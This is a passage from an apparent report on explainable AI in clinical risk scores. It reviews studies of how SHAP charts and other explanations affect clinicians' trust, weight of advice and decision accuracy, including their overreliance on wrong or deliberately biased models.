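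Subtracting a feature's SHAP value from the risk score can give the wrong answer when features work in combination. In the two-sign model, the predicted risk with low blood pressure alone is 10%, but a doctor who subtracts lactate's 20 points from the total of 40 would get 20%. Correcting the reading and running the model again gives the right number, and hospitals that want clinicians to question inputs should give them a way to do that.

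The chart helps much less when the doctor has information that isn't in the model. It can show that the score leaves out patient B's immune-suppressing drugs, as a plain list of inputs would, but not how much to raise the score to account for them.

The shares also add up to the prediction whether or not the prediction is right. If only 12 of every 100 patients like B develop sepsis at her hospital, the waterfall still totals 35%. Detecting that error requires outcome data from the hospital, but SHAP can help locate its source. Lundberg and colleagues applied the method to a model's errors instead of its predictions, using records of 147,000 hospital procedures, to identify which features were making the model worse over time. A developer could use this information to decide what to refit. If a model's curves can't be edited, changing how much a feature counts usually requires refitting the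 model.

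## Do explanations make clinicians more willing to accept a score?

In most studies, clinicians like explanations and say they trust a model more when it comes with one. Fewer studies have measured how explanations affect clinicians' decisions, and their results conflict. A clinician can like an explanation and report more trust in the score, yet make the same decision she would have made without the explanation.

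### Liking, trusting and following

Researchers measure liking and trust with questionnaires. To measure how far people follow advice, they ask for an estimate, show the model's estimate and ask again:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

Suppose a surgeon plans to have 2 units of blood ready for an operation, the system recommends 6, and she changes her order to 4. She has moved 2 of the 4 units between her plan and the recommendation, so her weight of advice is 0.5. The weight would be 0 if she had kept her original plan and 1 if she had ordered 6 units.

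Panigutti, Beretta and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding the impact of explanations on advice-taking*, used this measure with 28 health workers, 20 of them nurses, who estimated a patient's chance of a heart attack. The advice came from a neural network that answered only yes or no, which the researchers counted as 100% or 0%. When the screen also showed which past diagnoses had mattered to the network, the median weight of advice was 0.31, higher than with the answer alone. A nurse who first put the chance at 40% and then saw a yes would typically have ended at about 59%. The researchers used only patients for whom the network was right, so moving towards the advice was always an improvement, and the study could not show whether health workers would also follow wrong advice.

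Their formula ignores whether a clinician moves toward the advice or away from it. A surgeon who cut her order from 2 units to 1 after the system recommended 6 would score 0.25, the same as one who raised it to 3. The formula also gives no score for anyone who already agrees with the advice, so the researchers had to drop two participants.

Clinicians can like an explanation, or say they trust a score, without changing what they do. They may like a chart because it is colourful and quick to read. Saying they trust a system doesn't commit them to anything, and if asked straight after an explanation, they may say yes out of politeness. Changing an order for blood has consequences, so it also depends on how sure the doctor is of her own plan. *Algorithm-based advice taking and clinical judgement* cites earlier research in which people who were more confident in their own estimates took less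 advice. Conversely, a doctor who distrusts a sepsis score may follow it for fear of a lawsuit.

In *Using cancer risk algorithms to improve risk estimates and referral decisions*, general practitioners who learned where an algorithm came from and how accurate it was ended the study with a better opinion of it, but were no more willing to change their decisions to match it. Rago, Palfi and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring the Effect of Explanation Content and Format on User Comprehension*, cite a similar result for intensive-care doctors. How well those doctors said they understood an explanation did not correlate with how much it influenced what they did.

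### Sixty-three doctors and orders for blood

*Comparison of SHAP and clinician friendly explanations* (2025) reports the most informative experiment. Korean and American researchers gave written cases to 63 surgeons and physicians who had prescribed blood products before operations. The doctors decided on their own, saw a system's recommendation and decided again. The recommendation came alone, with a SHAP chart, or with a SHAP chart and a written interpretation in clinical terms. Every doctor used all three versions, and the researchers varied the order.

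The table shows the average weight of advice. The group sizes and the figures for all 63 doctors follow from the published subgroup averages.

| Group | Doctors | Result only | With SHAP | With SHAP and clinical interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| all | 63 | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.73 |
| faculty | 11 | 0.34 | 0.57 | 0.73 |
| fellows | 9 | 0.61 | 0.75 | 0.77 |
| residents | 43 | 0.51 | 0.59 | 0.73 |
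| medical departments | 24 | 0.53 | 0.64 | 0.79 |
| surgical departments | 20 | 0.48 | 0.50 | 0.58 |
| emergency departments | 14 | 0.43 | 0.69 | 0.83 |
| other departments | 5 | 0.58 | 0.65 | 0.82 |

With no explanation, doctors on average moved halfway toward the system's recommendation. The SHAP chart moved them a little further, and the written interpretation moved them about as much again. Without an explanation, faculty members, the most senior group, gave the recommendation the least weight, but they ended up giving it as much weight as the residents did. That is a large change, though it is based on 11 people.

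In the surgical departments, weight of advice went from 0.48 to 0.50 to 0.58, and the differences were not significant (p = 0.67). Yet participants there reported more trust in the system. Their questionnaire scores rose from 25.1 to 29.0 to 30.9, at least as much as in the medical departments, and they also found the explained versions easier to use. One possible reason they did not follow the advice much more closely is that surgeons know things about the planned operation that the system doesn't, but the experiment did not test this. With only 20 people in surgical departments, it could also have missed a real effect of moderate size. The researchers tested each department separately, which does not establish that surgeons differ from other doctors.

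Across all 63 doctors, those who reported more trust, satisfaction and ease of use also tended to accept more of the advice. Satisfaction with the explanation rose most, from 18.6 to 27.0 to 31.9, but the first figure is hard to interpret because the first version had no explanation. Ratings of unnecessary complexity stayed the same, which suggests that doctors did not find an extra paragraph of text burdensome, at least away from a busy ward.

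No participant saw the clinical interpretation without the SHAP chart, so the experiment cannot show whether the chart added anything to the effect of the text. A hospital might get the same result from a short written interpretation alone.

The experiment also measured how far clinicians accepted the advice, not whether they were right to accept it. If the system recommended 6 units for a patient who needed 2, a weight of advice of 0.73 would be a worse outcome than 0.50. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) concludes from earlier studies that almost every type of explanation changes how much weight clinicians give to advice, without necessarily helping them tell correct advice from incorrect.

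### Which explanations clinicians prefer

Clinicians comparing types of explanation usually prefer feature attributions such as SHAP. Haas, Högemann and Thomas (2026), in *Prescribing a dose of transparency*, interviewed 12 cardiologists, two heart-failure nurses and an internist in Germany about a prototype that warns of worsening heart failure. Each saw three explanations of the same patient's risk: a SHAP chart, a table of counterfactuals, and a rule listing conditions that were enough to produce the prediction. Twelve of the 15 ranked SHAP first, and ten put the rule last. Participants liked the SHAP chart's bars and colours and could take it in quickly. Ten also said it matched their own view of the case, and one remarked that they would have guessed the same top factor.

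Brown, Oguss and colleagues (2026), in *How Best to Explain Machine Learning Models to Clinicians*, ran a larger comparison with 39 nurses and physicians at two American university hospitals. Their model was a relative of the eCARTv5 deterioration score. They used Integrated Gradients to attribute its score to individual features by comparing the patient with a baseline, as SHAP does. On a scale from −2 (strong disagreement) to +2 (strong agreement), participants gave an average of 0.54 to the statement that the attributions had increased their trust. The averages for counterfactuals and rules were 0.37 and 0.30. All three fall between "neutral" and "agree somewhat", so on average participants agreed only mildly that the explanations had increased their trust.

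Brown and colleagues also measured the explanations' influence without asking about it. Before seeing any explanation, participants listed the five features they thought most important for the patient, and they could revise the list after each explanation. On average, they changed 0.81 of the five places after an attribution and 0.54 after a counterfactual. Most of the time, then, an explanation barely changed the clinician's own account of the patient. All five patients were at high risk and the model had flagged them all, so the study did not test whether an explanation could persuade a doctor to accept a doubtful score.

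Physicians considered explanations more important after using them, while nurses' opinions did not change. Brown and colleagues suspect that nurses follow set protocols more often and have less use for explanations. Eighteen of the 39 participants wanted more than one type of explanation, and 30 wanted to see only the top few features.

In *Which explanations do clinicians prefer?*, Bergomi, Nicora and colleagues (2025) asked ten clinicians in Pavia, Italy, about explanations for predictions of whether COVID-19 patients needed a hospital bed. These clinicians also preferred SHAP overall, over a small decision tree fitted around the patient and a Bayesian network, a model that people can read as a diagram of linked probabilities. Two clinicians rated each case separately, and no pair reached even moderate agreement on how understandable or useful the explanations were. Individual doctors can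 therefore differ widely even when a group has an overall favourite.

The ten clinicians agreed with 86% of the predictions on average, although half of the predictions were wrong and the clinicians knew that some were. They must therefore have accepted at least 72% of the wrong ones on average. A prediction counted as wrong if it differed from what the hospital had done during the pandemic, which was not always the best choice. The researchers also showed the correct predictions first, which may have built up confidence. Nobody judged the cases without explanations, so the study does not show whether the explanations caused the high agreement.

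*An Incremental Explanation of Inference in Hybrid Bayesian Networks* (2020) made such a comparison, with less encouraging results. Ten clinicians, in matched pairs, each reviewed 16 cases. One clinician in each pair saw only the prediction, and the other also saw an explanation. The study found no sign that the explanation increased trust (p = 0.82), even though 71% of the clinicians' own accounts of the cases resembled it. A study of ten people could easily miss a modest effect. But the contrast with Brown's results is a reason for caution, because people who say that an explanation raised their trust are guessing how much they would have trusted the score without it.

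### Finding the longest bar and knowing what it means

Clinicians can like an explanation without understanding it. In the German interviews, the SHAP chart confused seven of the 15 participants at some point, more than either of the other explanations did. Several found the axis labels and units unclear, and one cardiologist said, "I don't know what a SHAP value is". A short explanation from the interviewer cleared this up, but doctors using the chart on a night shift would not have that help.

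Nine participants commented favourably on what the chart showed about the prediction's reliability, but a SHAP chart contains almost no information about that. This more serious misunderstanding may have gone uncorrected. The model was trained on only 173 sets of laboratory results, and Haas and colleagues state that it is not fit for use on patients.

Rago and colleagues tested understanding directly, using QCancer, a British formula that estimates the risk of cancer from symptoms and risk factors. Their participants were 94 members of the public and 69 medical students, none of them practising clinicians. Each person saw a SHAP chart for some patients and a simpler explanation for others. The simpler explanation showed how much the predicted risk would fall if a single feature had a healthy baseline value. Some participants saw it as a chart and others as sentences.

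Both groups felt they understood the sentences better than the SHAP chart. On a scale of 0 to 10, the public rated their understanding at 6.55 for the sentences and 5.62 for the chart, and the students gave 6.73 and 6.18. The researchers then asked them to choose which of four descriptions explained what the percentages meant. For SHAP, neither group did better than guessing. For the simpler explanation, only the students did, and an estimated 39% of them chose correctly. Most students could not interpret the percentages, even though 86% had correctly named the most important feature for at least three of their four patients.

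The simpler explanation can also mislead doctors who treat its figures as shares of the total risk, as they could with SHAP. One fictitious patient, a 65-year-old heavy smoker with difficulty swallowing, had a predicted risk of 31.9%. The explanatory sentences attributed 30.8 percentage points to her difficulty swallowing, 28.7 to her age and 22.1 to indigestion, which together come to more than two and a half times her risk. Each figure is correct, because the risk depends on the combination of factors and would fall sharply without any one of them.

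Charts have not always made scores more acceptable, perhaps because clinicians understood them poorly. In an earlier study of GPs by Pálfi and colleagues, a chart of how much each factor counted in a QCancer estimate did not increase their trust in the algorithm or their use of it. The researchers suspected that the GPs had found the chart hard to follow.

### When clinicians look at the explanation

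Participants in these experiments have to consider the explanation on the screen, whereas a doctor on a ward can choose whether to look at it. Wu, Vera and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing Human-Centered AI in Clinical Decision Support*, asked 16 HIV clinicians in South Carolina, including physicians, pharmacists, social workers and case managers, about a prototype that displays a patient's risk of treatment failure. A LIME explanation listed the features behind the risk.

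Participants wanted the explanation chiefly when the score differed from their own judgement. One said that if the system rated a patient as high risk and they thought the risk was moderate or low, "I might click on it", but they did not expect to look further if the two matched. This is only one person's stated intention, and the prototype was a mock-up with three fixed cases, so there was no record of real clicks. But *Explainable AI in hospital clinical decision support systems* (Van Dort, Engelsma and colleagues, 2026), a review of 16 interview studies, similarly concludes that health professionals mostly use explanations to check a model's output.

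Checking the explanation only after disagreeing with the score is a sensible way to save time, and the explanation could then help a doctor decide whether to override the score. But if the doctor's judgment and the score are wrong in the same way, for instance because both rely on a faulty laboratory result, the doctor won't open the explanation that might have revealed the error.

Several of the HIV clinicians also wanted explanations to show how much each factor contributed to a patient's risk, so that they could act on the largest. One said that if half of a patient's risk came from having no transport, they would fix that first. Transport may well be worth fixing, but explanations cannot safely be used to choose interventions this way, because a feature's share of a prediction is not the amount by which the risk would fall if someone changed that feature. Other clinicians had no interest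 in the weights. One who had already judged the risk from the patient's viral load wanted the system to suggest an intervention.

Willingness to accept the score also varied by role. Prescribing clinicians were more sceptical and worried about who would be liable for a decision. Support and coordination staff trusted the prototype more, sometimes without giving a reason. One sceptic was open to using it alongside normal practice for a while to see whether it helped.

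### Small studies of unfinished tools

*A Survey on Human-Centered Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (Gambetti, Han and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 31 evaluations of explanations in clinical tools. Explanations generally increased clinicians' trust and their confidence in a diagnosis, but often took more mental effort and did not match how clinicians reason. The typical study had fewer than 25 clinicians. Brown and colleagues describe their group of 39 as one of the largest so far.

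Samples this small provide only weak evidence. If ten clinicians chose between two charts at random, a split of eight to two or wider would occur about 11% of the time. Most participants are volunteers from university hospitals, and the German study recruited participants through the researchers' professional networks. People who agree to spend an hour discussing an AI tool may be more willing than their colleagues to accept one.

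Many developers do not ask clinicians about their explanations. Haas and colleagues cite a review of 213 studies of AI for heart disease in which almost half did not evaluate their explanations, and only 11% used feedback from health professionals.

The results are also weak evidence about daily work, because only four of the 16 hospital studies that Van Dort and colleagues reviewed involved a tool already in use. TREWS was one of them. The rest tested prototypes or systems awaiting launch, often with time to think and a researcher at hand. In one of these, clinicians in a children's intensive care unit considered a SHAP display for predicting deaths, and one of them mentioned "some of the mental gymnastics you'd have to do" to read it at three in the morning.

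## Do explanations change clinical decisions, and for the better?

To test whether an explanation improves clinicians' decisions, researchers have to give clinicians the same advice with and without the explanation and compare their decisions with a reference answer. Some of the advice has to be wrong, because otherwise a clinician who agrees with everything will look as good as one who has understood the explanation.

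### Right advice and wrong advice

Suppose an explanation simply makes clinicians more likely to agree with a model. The figures in this table are invented.

| | Advice alone | Advice with explanation |
|---|---|---|
| correct decisions when the advice is right | 85% | 90% |
| correct decisions when the advice is wrong | 50% | 35% |
| all decisions, if the model is right for 80 patients in 100 | 78% | 79% |
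| all decisions, if the model is right for 60 patients in 100 | 71% | 68% |

The explanation appears to help a little with the more accurate model but does harm with the less accurate one. The two effects cancel out when the model is right for 75 patients in 100. In this example, the explanation increases overreliance, the researchers' term for following a model's output when it is wrong. An experiment that used only correct advice would show a gain of five points but would not detect the loss caused by wrong advice.

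Several encouraging results come from studies that omit part of this comparison. In 2018 Scott Lundberg, one of the inventors of SHAP, and his colleagues reported that anaesthetists predicted low blood oxygen during surgery better with an explained risk score than with no score. It is therefore unclear how much of the improvement came from the explanation and how much from the score. *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays* comes closer to the comparison needed, because some physicians received advice with marks on the X-ray and others received it without them. Physicians were most accurate with marked advice from an AI, and those who were not specialists in the task gained most. But all the advice was correct, as it was in *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening*, whose researchers acknowledge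 that agreeing with incorrect advice has different implications.

Wrong advice can lead physicians to worse diagnoses even when it comes without an explanation. In *Do as AI say*, an earlier experiment, physicians diagnosed chest X-rays using advice written by human experts. Some of the advice was inaccurate, and some was labelled as coming from an AI. Inaccurate advice significantly lowered the physicians' accuracy, whether or not it was labelled as AI advice. An explanation meant as a safeguard has to reduce that loss of accuracy.

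### Fluids, antidepressants and insulin

Intensive-care clinicians often followed the AI Clinician's recommendations on fluids and vasopressors only in part. *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2023) tested the system in a controlled experiment, in which 86 intensive-care doctors used a computer to prescribe both treatments for 16 patients with sepsis. For some patients the doctors saw only the case. For others they also saw the doses other doctors had chosen, the AI's recommendation, or the recommendation with a list of the features that had most influenced it.

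| Added information | Average change in fluid dose | Average change in vasopressor dose |
|---|---|---|
| other doctors' doses | 70 ml/h | 0.04 mcg/kg/min |
| AI recommendation | 90 ml/h | 0.05 mcg/kg/min |
| AI recommendation with explanation | 85 ml/h | 0.05 mcg/kg/min |

The recommendation changed what doctors prescribed, and adding an explanation did not increase its influence. The figures count a change in either direction as positive, so chance alone would produce some apparent change, which is why the 70 ml/h change when doctors saw other doctors' doses was not statistically significant. Nobody knows the right dose for these patients, so the experiment could not show whether the prescriptions improved.

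The doctors also rated how useful the explanations were. Average ratings were low, about 2 out of 5, and a doctor's rating did not predict how closely she followed the explained advice. This weakens the evidence from the many studies that rely on clinicians' own reports of whether an explanation helped them.

*How machine-learning recommendations influence clinician treatment selections* (Jacobs, Pradier and colleagues, 2021) measured the accuracy of antidepressant choices, which is possible because experts can agree on better and worse drugs for a given patient. Five specialists scored 24 drugs for each of five invented patients, giving 1 to the best choices, 0.5 to fair ones and 0 to the worst. The researchers then asked 220 clinicians, most of them psychiatrists, to choose a drug, sometimes with a simulated machine-learning recommendation. The recommendation was right two times out of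 three, so the system alone would have scored 0.667. The clinicians averaged 0.357 without recommendations and 0.356 with them.

Their scores with advice varied with whether it was right and how the researchers explained it.

| Explanation | Score with right advice | Score with wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0.394 | 0.298 |
| a note that the advice was based on diagnosis codes | 0.357 | 0.311 |
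| four features of the patient's history | 0.397 | 0.262 |
| experts' prescribing rules of thumb | 0.390 | 0.327 |

When the advice was right, the list of features made no difference. When it was wrong, clinicians who saw the features scored significantly lower than clinicians who had no advice (0.262 against 0.357). This does not prove that explanations make bad advice worse, because clinicians who received the same wrong advice without an explanation scored 0.298, and the confidence intervals for 0.262 and 0.298 overlap widely. The experiment does show that wrong advice does harm and that a list of features did not prevent it.

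Jacobs and colleagues labelled each recommendation as coming from a different model, so clinicians could not learn how far to trust any one model, as they might with months of use on a ward. Many ignored the advice altogether. Clinicians who called themselves extremely familiar with machine learning chose the recommended drug 5% of the time, compared with 34% for those with no familiarity.

The most favourable treatment study is also the smallest. In *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* (He, Ying and colleagues, 2026), eight clinicians set insulin doses for 40 patients in three rounds at least a week apart. Measured against reference doses from three diabetes specialists, the clinicians' average error was 1.14 units unaided, 1.01 with a model's recommended dose and 0.89 with the dose and an explanation. The improvement from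 adding the explanation was not statistically significant, and because the rounds always came in the same order, practice on the same cases may account for some of it. The clinicians' confidence rose more clearly, from 7.2 out of 10 to 7.8 and then 8.5.

In ten of the cases, the researchers replaced the real explanations with faulty ones made by shuffling which feature had which effect, and did not tell the clinicians. The benefit shrank and sometimes reversed, especially for junior clinicians. The measure of benefit combines accuracy with confidence, so it is unclear how much worse the doses became. The result suggests that the clinicians had read the explanations and that the less experienced ones could not tell the real explanations from the faulty ones.

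The method behind the sound explanations could also make errors in the dosing model harder to notice. Specialists reviewed early versions and gave the developers rules, for instance that a rise in blood glucose should not count as a reason to lower the insulin. The rules constrain the explanations but don't change the model. Afterwards, the ten factors listed as most important matched the specialists' own choices 81% of the time, up from 59%. If the model had learned something wrong about glucose, a corrected explanation would be less likely to reveal it.

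### Two risk scores

CORONET is a risk score from 0 to 3 that helps decide whether a cancer patient with COVID-19 needs to be in hospital, with discharge recommended below 1. In *Assessing the communication gap between AI models and healthcare professionals*, Wysocki, Davies and colleagues (2022) showed 23 health professionals ten invented patients. The first five came with only the score, and the next five also had a SHAP bar chart and a plot of earlier patients.

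In each set, the score wrongly recommended sending one patient home, because it covers only the severity of COVID-19. Without the explanation, 15 of the 23 followed this advice for a patient who needed admission for complications of chemotherapy he had received three days before. With the explanation, 11 of the 23 followed it for another patient who had recently had chemotherapy. The explanation may have helped, but four fewer mistakes is weak evidence, because the two patients differed and everyone saw them in the same order.

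The deciding fact was in the case notes but not in the model, so clinicians had to notice that it was missing from the SHAP chart, and roughly half did not.

Participants also agreed with the score faster when they had the explanation, taking a median of 38 seconds instead of 48. Wysocki and colleagues suspect overreliance, though they accept that people may have got used to the task. When participants went against the score, they took 84 seconds with the explanation and 61 without, a difference that could be due to chance.

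A better forecast does not always lead to a different decision. In *The Impact of Machine Learning Mortality Risk Prediction on Clinician Prognostic Accuracy*, Parikh, Ferrell and colleagues (2025) asked 51 American oncologists how long three invented patients with advanced lung cancer would live. An estimate counted as accurate if it was within a third of a published index's figure. After the oncologists saw a forecast from a hypothetical algorithm, their accuracy rose by 20.9 percentage points from 54.9%. Part of this gain came from the study's design. The forecast in months was a range centred on the index's figure, so any oncologist who copied it was certain to be counted as accurate.

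Recommendations hardly changed, with referrals to palliative care rising by 0.7 points and recommendations to discuss the patient's wishes for future care by 1.3. Parikh and colleagues suggest that algorithms that emphasize explainability more might have a greater effect on decisions, but none of their forecasts came with an explanation, so the experiment did not test this. Strong evidence already supports early palliative care for such patients, and an oncologist who accepts that evidence may refer them whatever the forecast.

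Accuracy depended heavily on how the forecast was worded. Giving life expectancy in months raised it by 27.4 points, while describing the patient's prognosis as good or poor compared with the oncologist's other patients raised it by 2.0 points, which could be due to chance. No explanation in the treatment experiments had an effect close to 27.4 points.

### Diagnosis with biased models

Researchers have run larger and better-controlled experiments on diagnosis, where a reference answer is easier to agree on. In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) asked 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 American states to judge whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease had caused a patient's breathing to fail. Each clinician saw two cases without AI, three with a standard model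 and three with a deliberately biased model. About half of the clinicians, chosen at random, saw image-based explanations with all the predictions, and the others saw none.

Accuracy without AI was 73.0%. The table shows how it changed.

| Model | Prediction alone | Prediction with explanation |
|---|---|---|
| standard | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| biased | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

Diagnoses were slightly better with explanations in both rows, whereas explanations that merely persuaded clinicians to follow the model would be expected to make diagnoses worse when the model was biased. But the gains are small. With the biased model, the explanation recovered 2.3 of the 11.3 points lost, with a confidence interval from a further loss of 2.7 points to a gain of 7.2. The experiment therefore rules out a full recovery but not a partial one, since 7.2 points would be almost two thirds of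 the loss.

According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, the explanation images highlighted irrelevant details, such as low bone density in patients over 80. This made the bias visible, but a clinician who saw the highlighted bones still had to work out that the model was responding to the patient's age, and then discount its diagnosis.

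In other imaging studies, most of the gain also came from the prediction rather than the explanation. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues, 2026) reviews 51 studies in which clinicians assessed explanations. In one, 35 neurosurgeons were right 82.5% of the time alone, 87.7% with AI and 88.5% with AI and heat maps. The reviewers rated only eight of the studies as having a low risk of bias, partly because many involved fewer than ten clinicians.

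### Which explanation, and for whom

*Care to Explain?* (Prinster, Mahmood and colleagues, 2024) found that the type of explanation given with AI advice affected physicians' diagnostic performance and trust, even when they were unaware of it. In the study, 220 physicians, 132 of them radiologists, read chest X-rays with AI advice. Some explanations pointed to an area of the image, while others gave more general reasons and showed similar images from earlier patients (Health Imaging, *Are providers too trusting of AI's advice?*). Physicians tended to trust the AI more quickly when the explanation pointed to an area, whether or not the AI was right (Applied Radiology, *Study Says Incorrect AI Advice Influences Diagnostic Decisions*). Because the experiment compared the two types with each other, it cannot show whether either was better than no explanation.

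People can also differ widely in ways that an average does not show. In *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence* (Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues, 2025), nine sonographers and one obstetric registrar estimated the age of fetuses from ultrasound images. Their average error was 23.5 days by eye, 15.7 days with a model's estimate, and 14.3 days when they also saw explanations that compared parts of the image with images of known age. The last improvement could easily be due to chance (p = 0.6).

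The explanations affected clinicians in opposite ways. One clinician's agreement with the model rose from 49% of images to 98%, and another's fell from 97% to 69%. Some became more accurate and some less, and nothing the researchers had recorded beforehand, such as age or experience, predicted which. The clinicians who called the explanations helpful were the ones who improved. This contradicts the finding about the intensive-care doctors, but the result comes from ten people.

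The model alone was off by 9.4 days on average, less than the clinicians' best average, and they would have done better to follow it more often. Nicolson and colleagues counted an estimate as underreliance if the clinician did not rely on the model when it was closer to the truth, and as overreliance if she relied on it when it was further away. With explanations, underreliance was about twice as common. The task was unusual, however, because sonographers normally measure a fetus rather than judge its age by eye.

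The newest explanations are written in fluent prose. In *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested 153 primary care physicians and 623 lay people on images of skin disease. Participants saw an AI prediction alone or with similar images, a heat map, or a plain-language explanation written by a large language model. Zewe reports in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, MIT's account of the study, that the physicians did best with the prediction alone and that the language model's explanations helped them least. The study appeared in Nature Medicine in 2026.

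Lay people were more accurate with every kind of explanation, but mainly because they deferred to a good model. They believed the language model's explanations whether right or wrong, found vague ones more convincing, and were more confident in their wrong answers. Those who did worst without help deferred most. Physicians mostly caught the AI's mistakes, but Nagendran and colleagues cite a study in which only 10% of 50 general practitioners disagreed with wrong AI advice on a skin problem.

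*LLM reasoning format shapes radiology accuracy* describes another experiment, in which GPT-4 gave radiologists one of three kinds of answer, with its mistakes left in: a single diagnosis with little or no reasoning, a list of five possible diagnoses with short justifications, or a step-by-step argument. The radiologists' diagnoses were most accurate with the step-by-step arguments, which were the longest explanations. One possible reason for the difference is that a radiologist can check each step of an argument against the scan, but not a general justification. Nobody has tested the two kinds of explanation on the same doctors and images.

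### Before or after a first judgement

In the skin experiments, both physicians and lay people did worse on cases where the AI was wrong if they saw its suggestion before making their own diagnosis. The lead researcher, Orson Xu, thinks clinicians catch bad explanations because they already have a diagnosis in mind and check the AI against it. If so, a tool that shows its answer first removes that protection. The researchers suggest asking users for a hypothesis first, then offering the AI's suggestion as a further possibility.

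Doctors who prescribed treatment before seeing a recommendation rejected most of the unsafe advice in a simulated intensive-care unit. In *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* (Festor, Nagendran and colleagues, 2025), 38 doctors each treated six simulated patients with sepsis, using a mannequin, a monitor and a paper chart, with an experimenter playing the nurse. For each patient, they prescribed fluids and vasopressors, then saw a recommendation supposedly from an AI and said whether they would stop a machine from carrying it out. They stopped 83% of the unsafe recommendations, and either stopped or asked for a senior opinion on 92%.

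That is reassuring, but the unsafe doses were extreme. One called for a sharp increase in a vasopressor for a patient whose blood pressure was already high. The smaller errors a real model might make would be harder to spot. The doctors also stopped 29% of the safe recommendations, so some of their vigilance was a general reluctance to follow the system's advice. Because every recommendation came with explanations, the experiment cannot show whether the explanations contributed to that vigilance.

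Many experiments ask for a first estimate because researchers cannot calculate the weight of advice without one. Doctors don't have to make an estimate before receiving a sepsis alert on a ward, and the alert may reach them before they have seen the patient. Experiments that require a first judgement may therefore underestimate how often clinicians will follow a wrong score in practice. A hospital could make doctors record an estimate before the screen shows the score, but this would take time with every patient and delay a warning that is meant to be early. Doctors at Duke asked for something similar when they wanted the call to come after they had examined the patient, perhaps for better reasons than convenience.

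### Pooling the experiments

Haag (2026), in *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, combined 33 experiments in which people chose between two answers. The experiments could come from any field. He measured each effect as a standardised mean difference, the gap between two groups' average scores divided by the spread of individual scores.

People given explained AI advice outperformed people who had no help by 0.52 standard deviations. They outperformed people given the same kind of advice without an explanation by 0.09 standard deviations (confidence interval 0.01 to 0.16). If scores follow a bell curve, someone with explained advice would outscore someone with no help about 64 times in 100, and someone with unexplained advice about 52 or 53 times.

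Even 0.09 is probably too high. Haag rated how much each experiment's design could have distorted its result, for example because the researchers did not describe how they assigned people to groups, or because they dropped participants afterwards.

| Risk of bias | Experiments | Effect of adding an explanation |
|---|---|---|
| low | 17 | 0.05 (not significant) |
| some concerns | 12 | 0.11 |
| high | 4 | 0.28 |

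Without the four weakest experiments, the overall effect was 0.07 and its confidence interval included zero. The effect was 0.11 for feature attributions such as SHAP, 0.07 for explanations by example and −0.02 for counterfactuals, but the differences between these types could be due to chance.

Haag excluded experiments in which the same person worked with several kinds of support. This rules out designs like those of the intensive-care, antidepressant and ultrasound experiments, so the meta-analysis is largely separate evidence that agrees with theirs. It has two limits for a hospital. Most participants were not making decisions for patients. The pooled score also combines right and wrong advice, like that in the third and fourth rows of the invented table, so an average close to zero could hide a gain on one and a loss on the other.

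Reviews confined to medicine are no more conclusive. In *Factors Influencing the Effectiveness of AI-Assisted Decision-Making in Medicine*, a 2025 review, explanations improved performance in five of 13 studies, made no difference in six and made it worse in two. This count gives a study of ten people the same weight as a study of 457. The review also cites two studies in which explanations lowered clinicians' trust when the advice was incorrect, as a safeguard should. Explanations can evidently work as intended in some circumstances, but researchers do not yet know which ones.

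### Why explanations add so little

Some of the explanations were poor. The one for the AI Clinician was only a list of important features, and several doctors commented that the features did not seem physiologically plausible. Nagendran and colleagues point out that a model may be valuable because it finds patterns doctors miss, but doctors who judge explanations by their plausibility will reject those patterns. Making explanations more plausible, as the insulin researchers did, may lead doctors to agree with a model more often without giving them better reasons to agree.

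Explanations may also have failed to change fluid doses further because the recommendation alone had already persuaded every doctor who was open to it. This does not explain why the psychiatrists, who mostly ignored the advice, were no more likely to follow it when it came with reasons.

Clinicians may not study the explanations when they most need them. In the simulated intensive-care unit, 19 of the doctors wore eye-tracking glasses. They looked at the AI's screen 37% more often when the recommendation was unsafe, but they paid no more attention to the explanations on it and did not look at the chart or the monitor more often. Apparently they recognised an absurd dose from the number and saw no need to know how the system had arrived at it. The insulin tool, in use at a Shanghai hospital since 2022, shows its explanation only when a doctor presses a button, so a busy doctor there may never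 see it.

When clinicians do read an explanation, it can mislead them. *Fool Me Once?* (2024) reports an experiment with medical images that varied the correctness of the advice and of the explanation separately. Explanations helped when both were correct or both were wrong. A correct explanation misled people into agreeing with wrong advice, and an inaccurate explanation attached to correct advice also hurt their performance.

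A SHAP chart can accurately show how a model reached a wrong prediction. If patient B's 35% overstates his risk of sepsis, a doctor who checks the chart will still find that his lactate, age and pulse are correct and that all three are good medical reasons for concern. She may therefore take the chart as confirming the 35%.

### Explanations in live care

These experiments used written cases, stored records, images or a mannequin, and none randomised the explanation during the care of real patients. The imaging studies that Ud Din and colleagues reviewed include some tools in clinical use, but a study of a tool tests its explanation only if some clinicians use the same tool without it.

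Explanations could have a weaker or stronger effect on a ward than in an experiment. Clinicians on a ward have less time to read them, which would weaken any effect. But they also see the same model for months, so they could learn from its explanations in which situations it tends to be wrong. Experiments with six or sixteen cases don't allow this.

A hospital that already runs a risk score could do such a trial fairly cheaply. It would show every doctor the score but add the explanation only in randomly chosen wards. This avoids the ethical difficulty of a holdout set, because no patient loses the prediction. The software could also record who opens the explanation and whether they then follow or override the score.

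The trial would have to be large because the likely effect is small. For the usual 80% chance of detecting an improvement from 75% to 77% correct decisions, researchers would need about 7,000 decisions in each group, and more if the same doctors made many of them. A score that runs in hundreds of hospitals produces that many alerts quickly. Since early treatment can prevent the outcome a score predicts, the researchers would do better to compare patients' health than count correct decisions.

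## Must a risk score be explainable, and who may change it?

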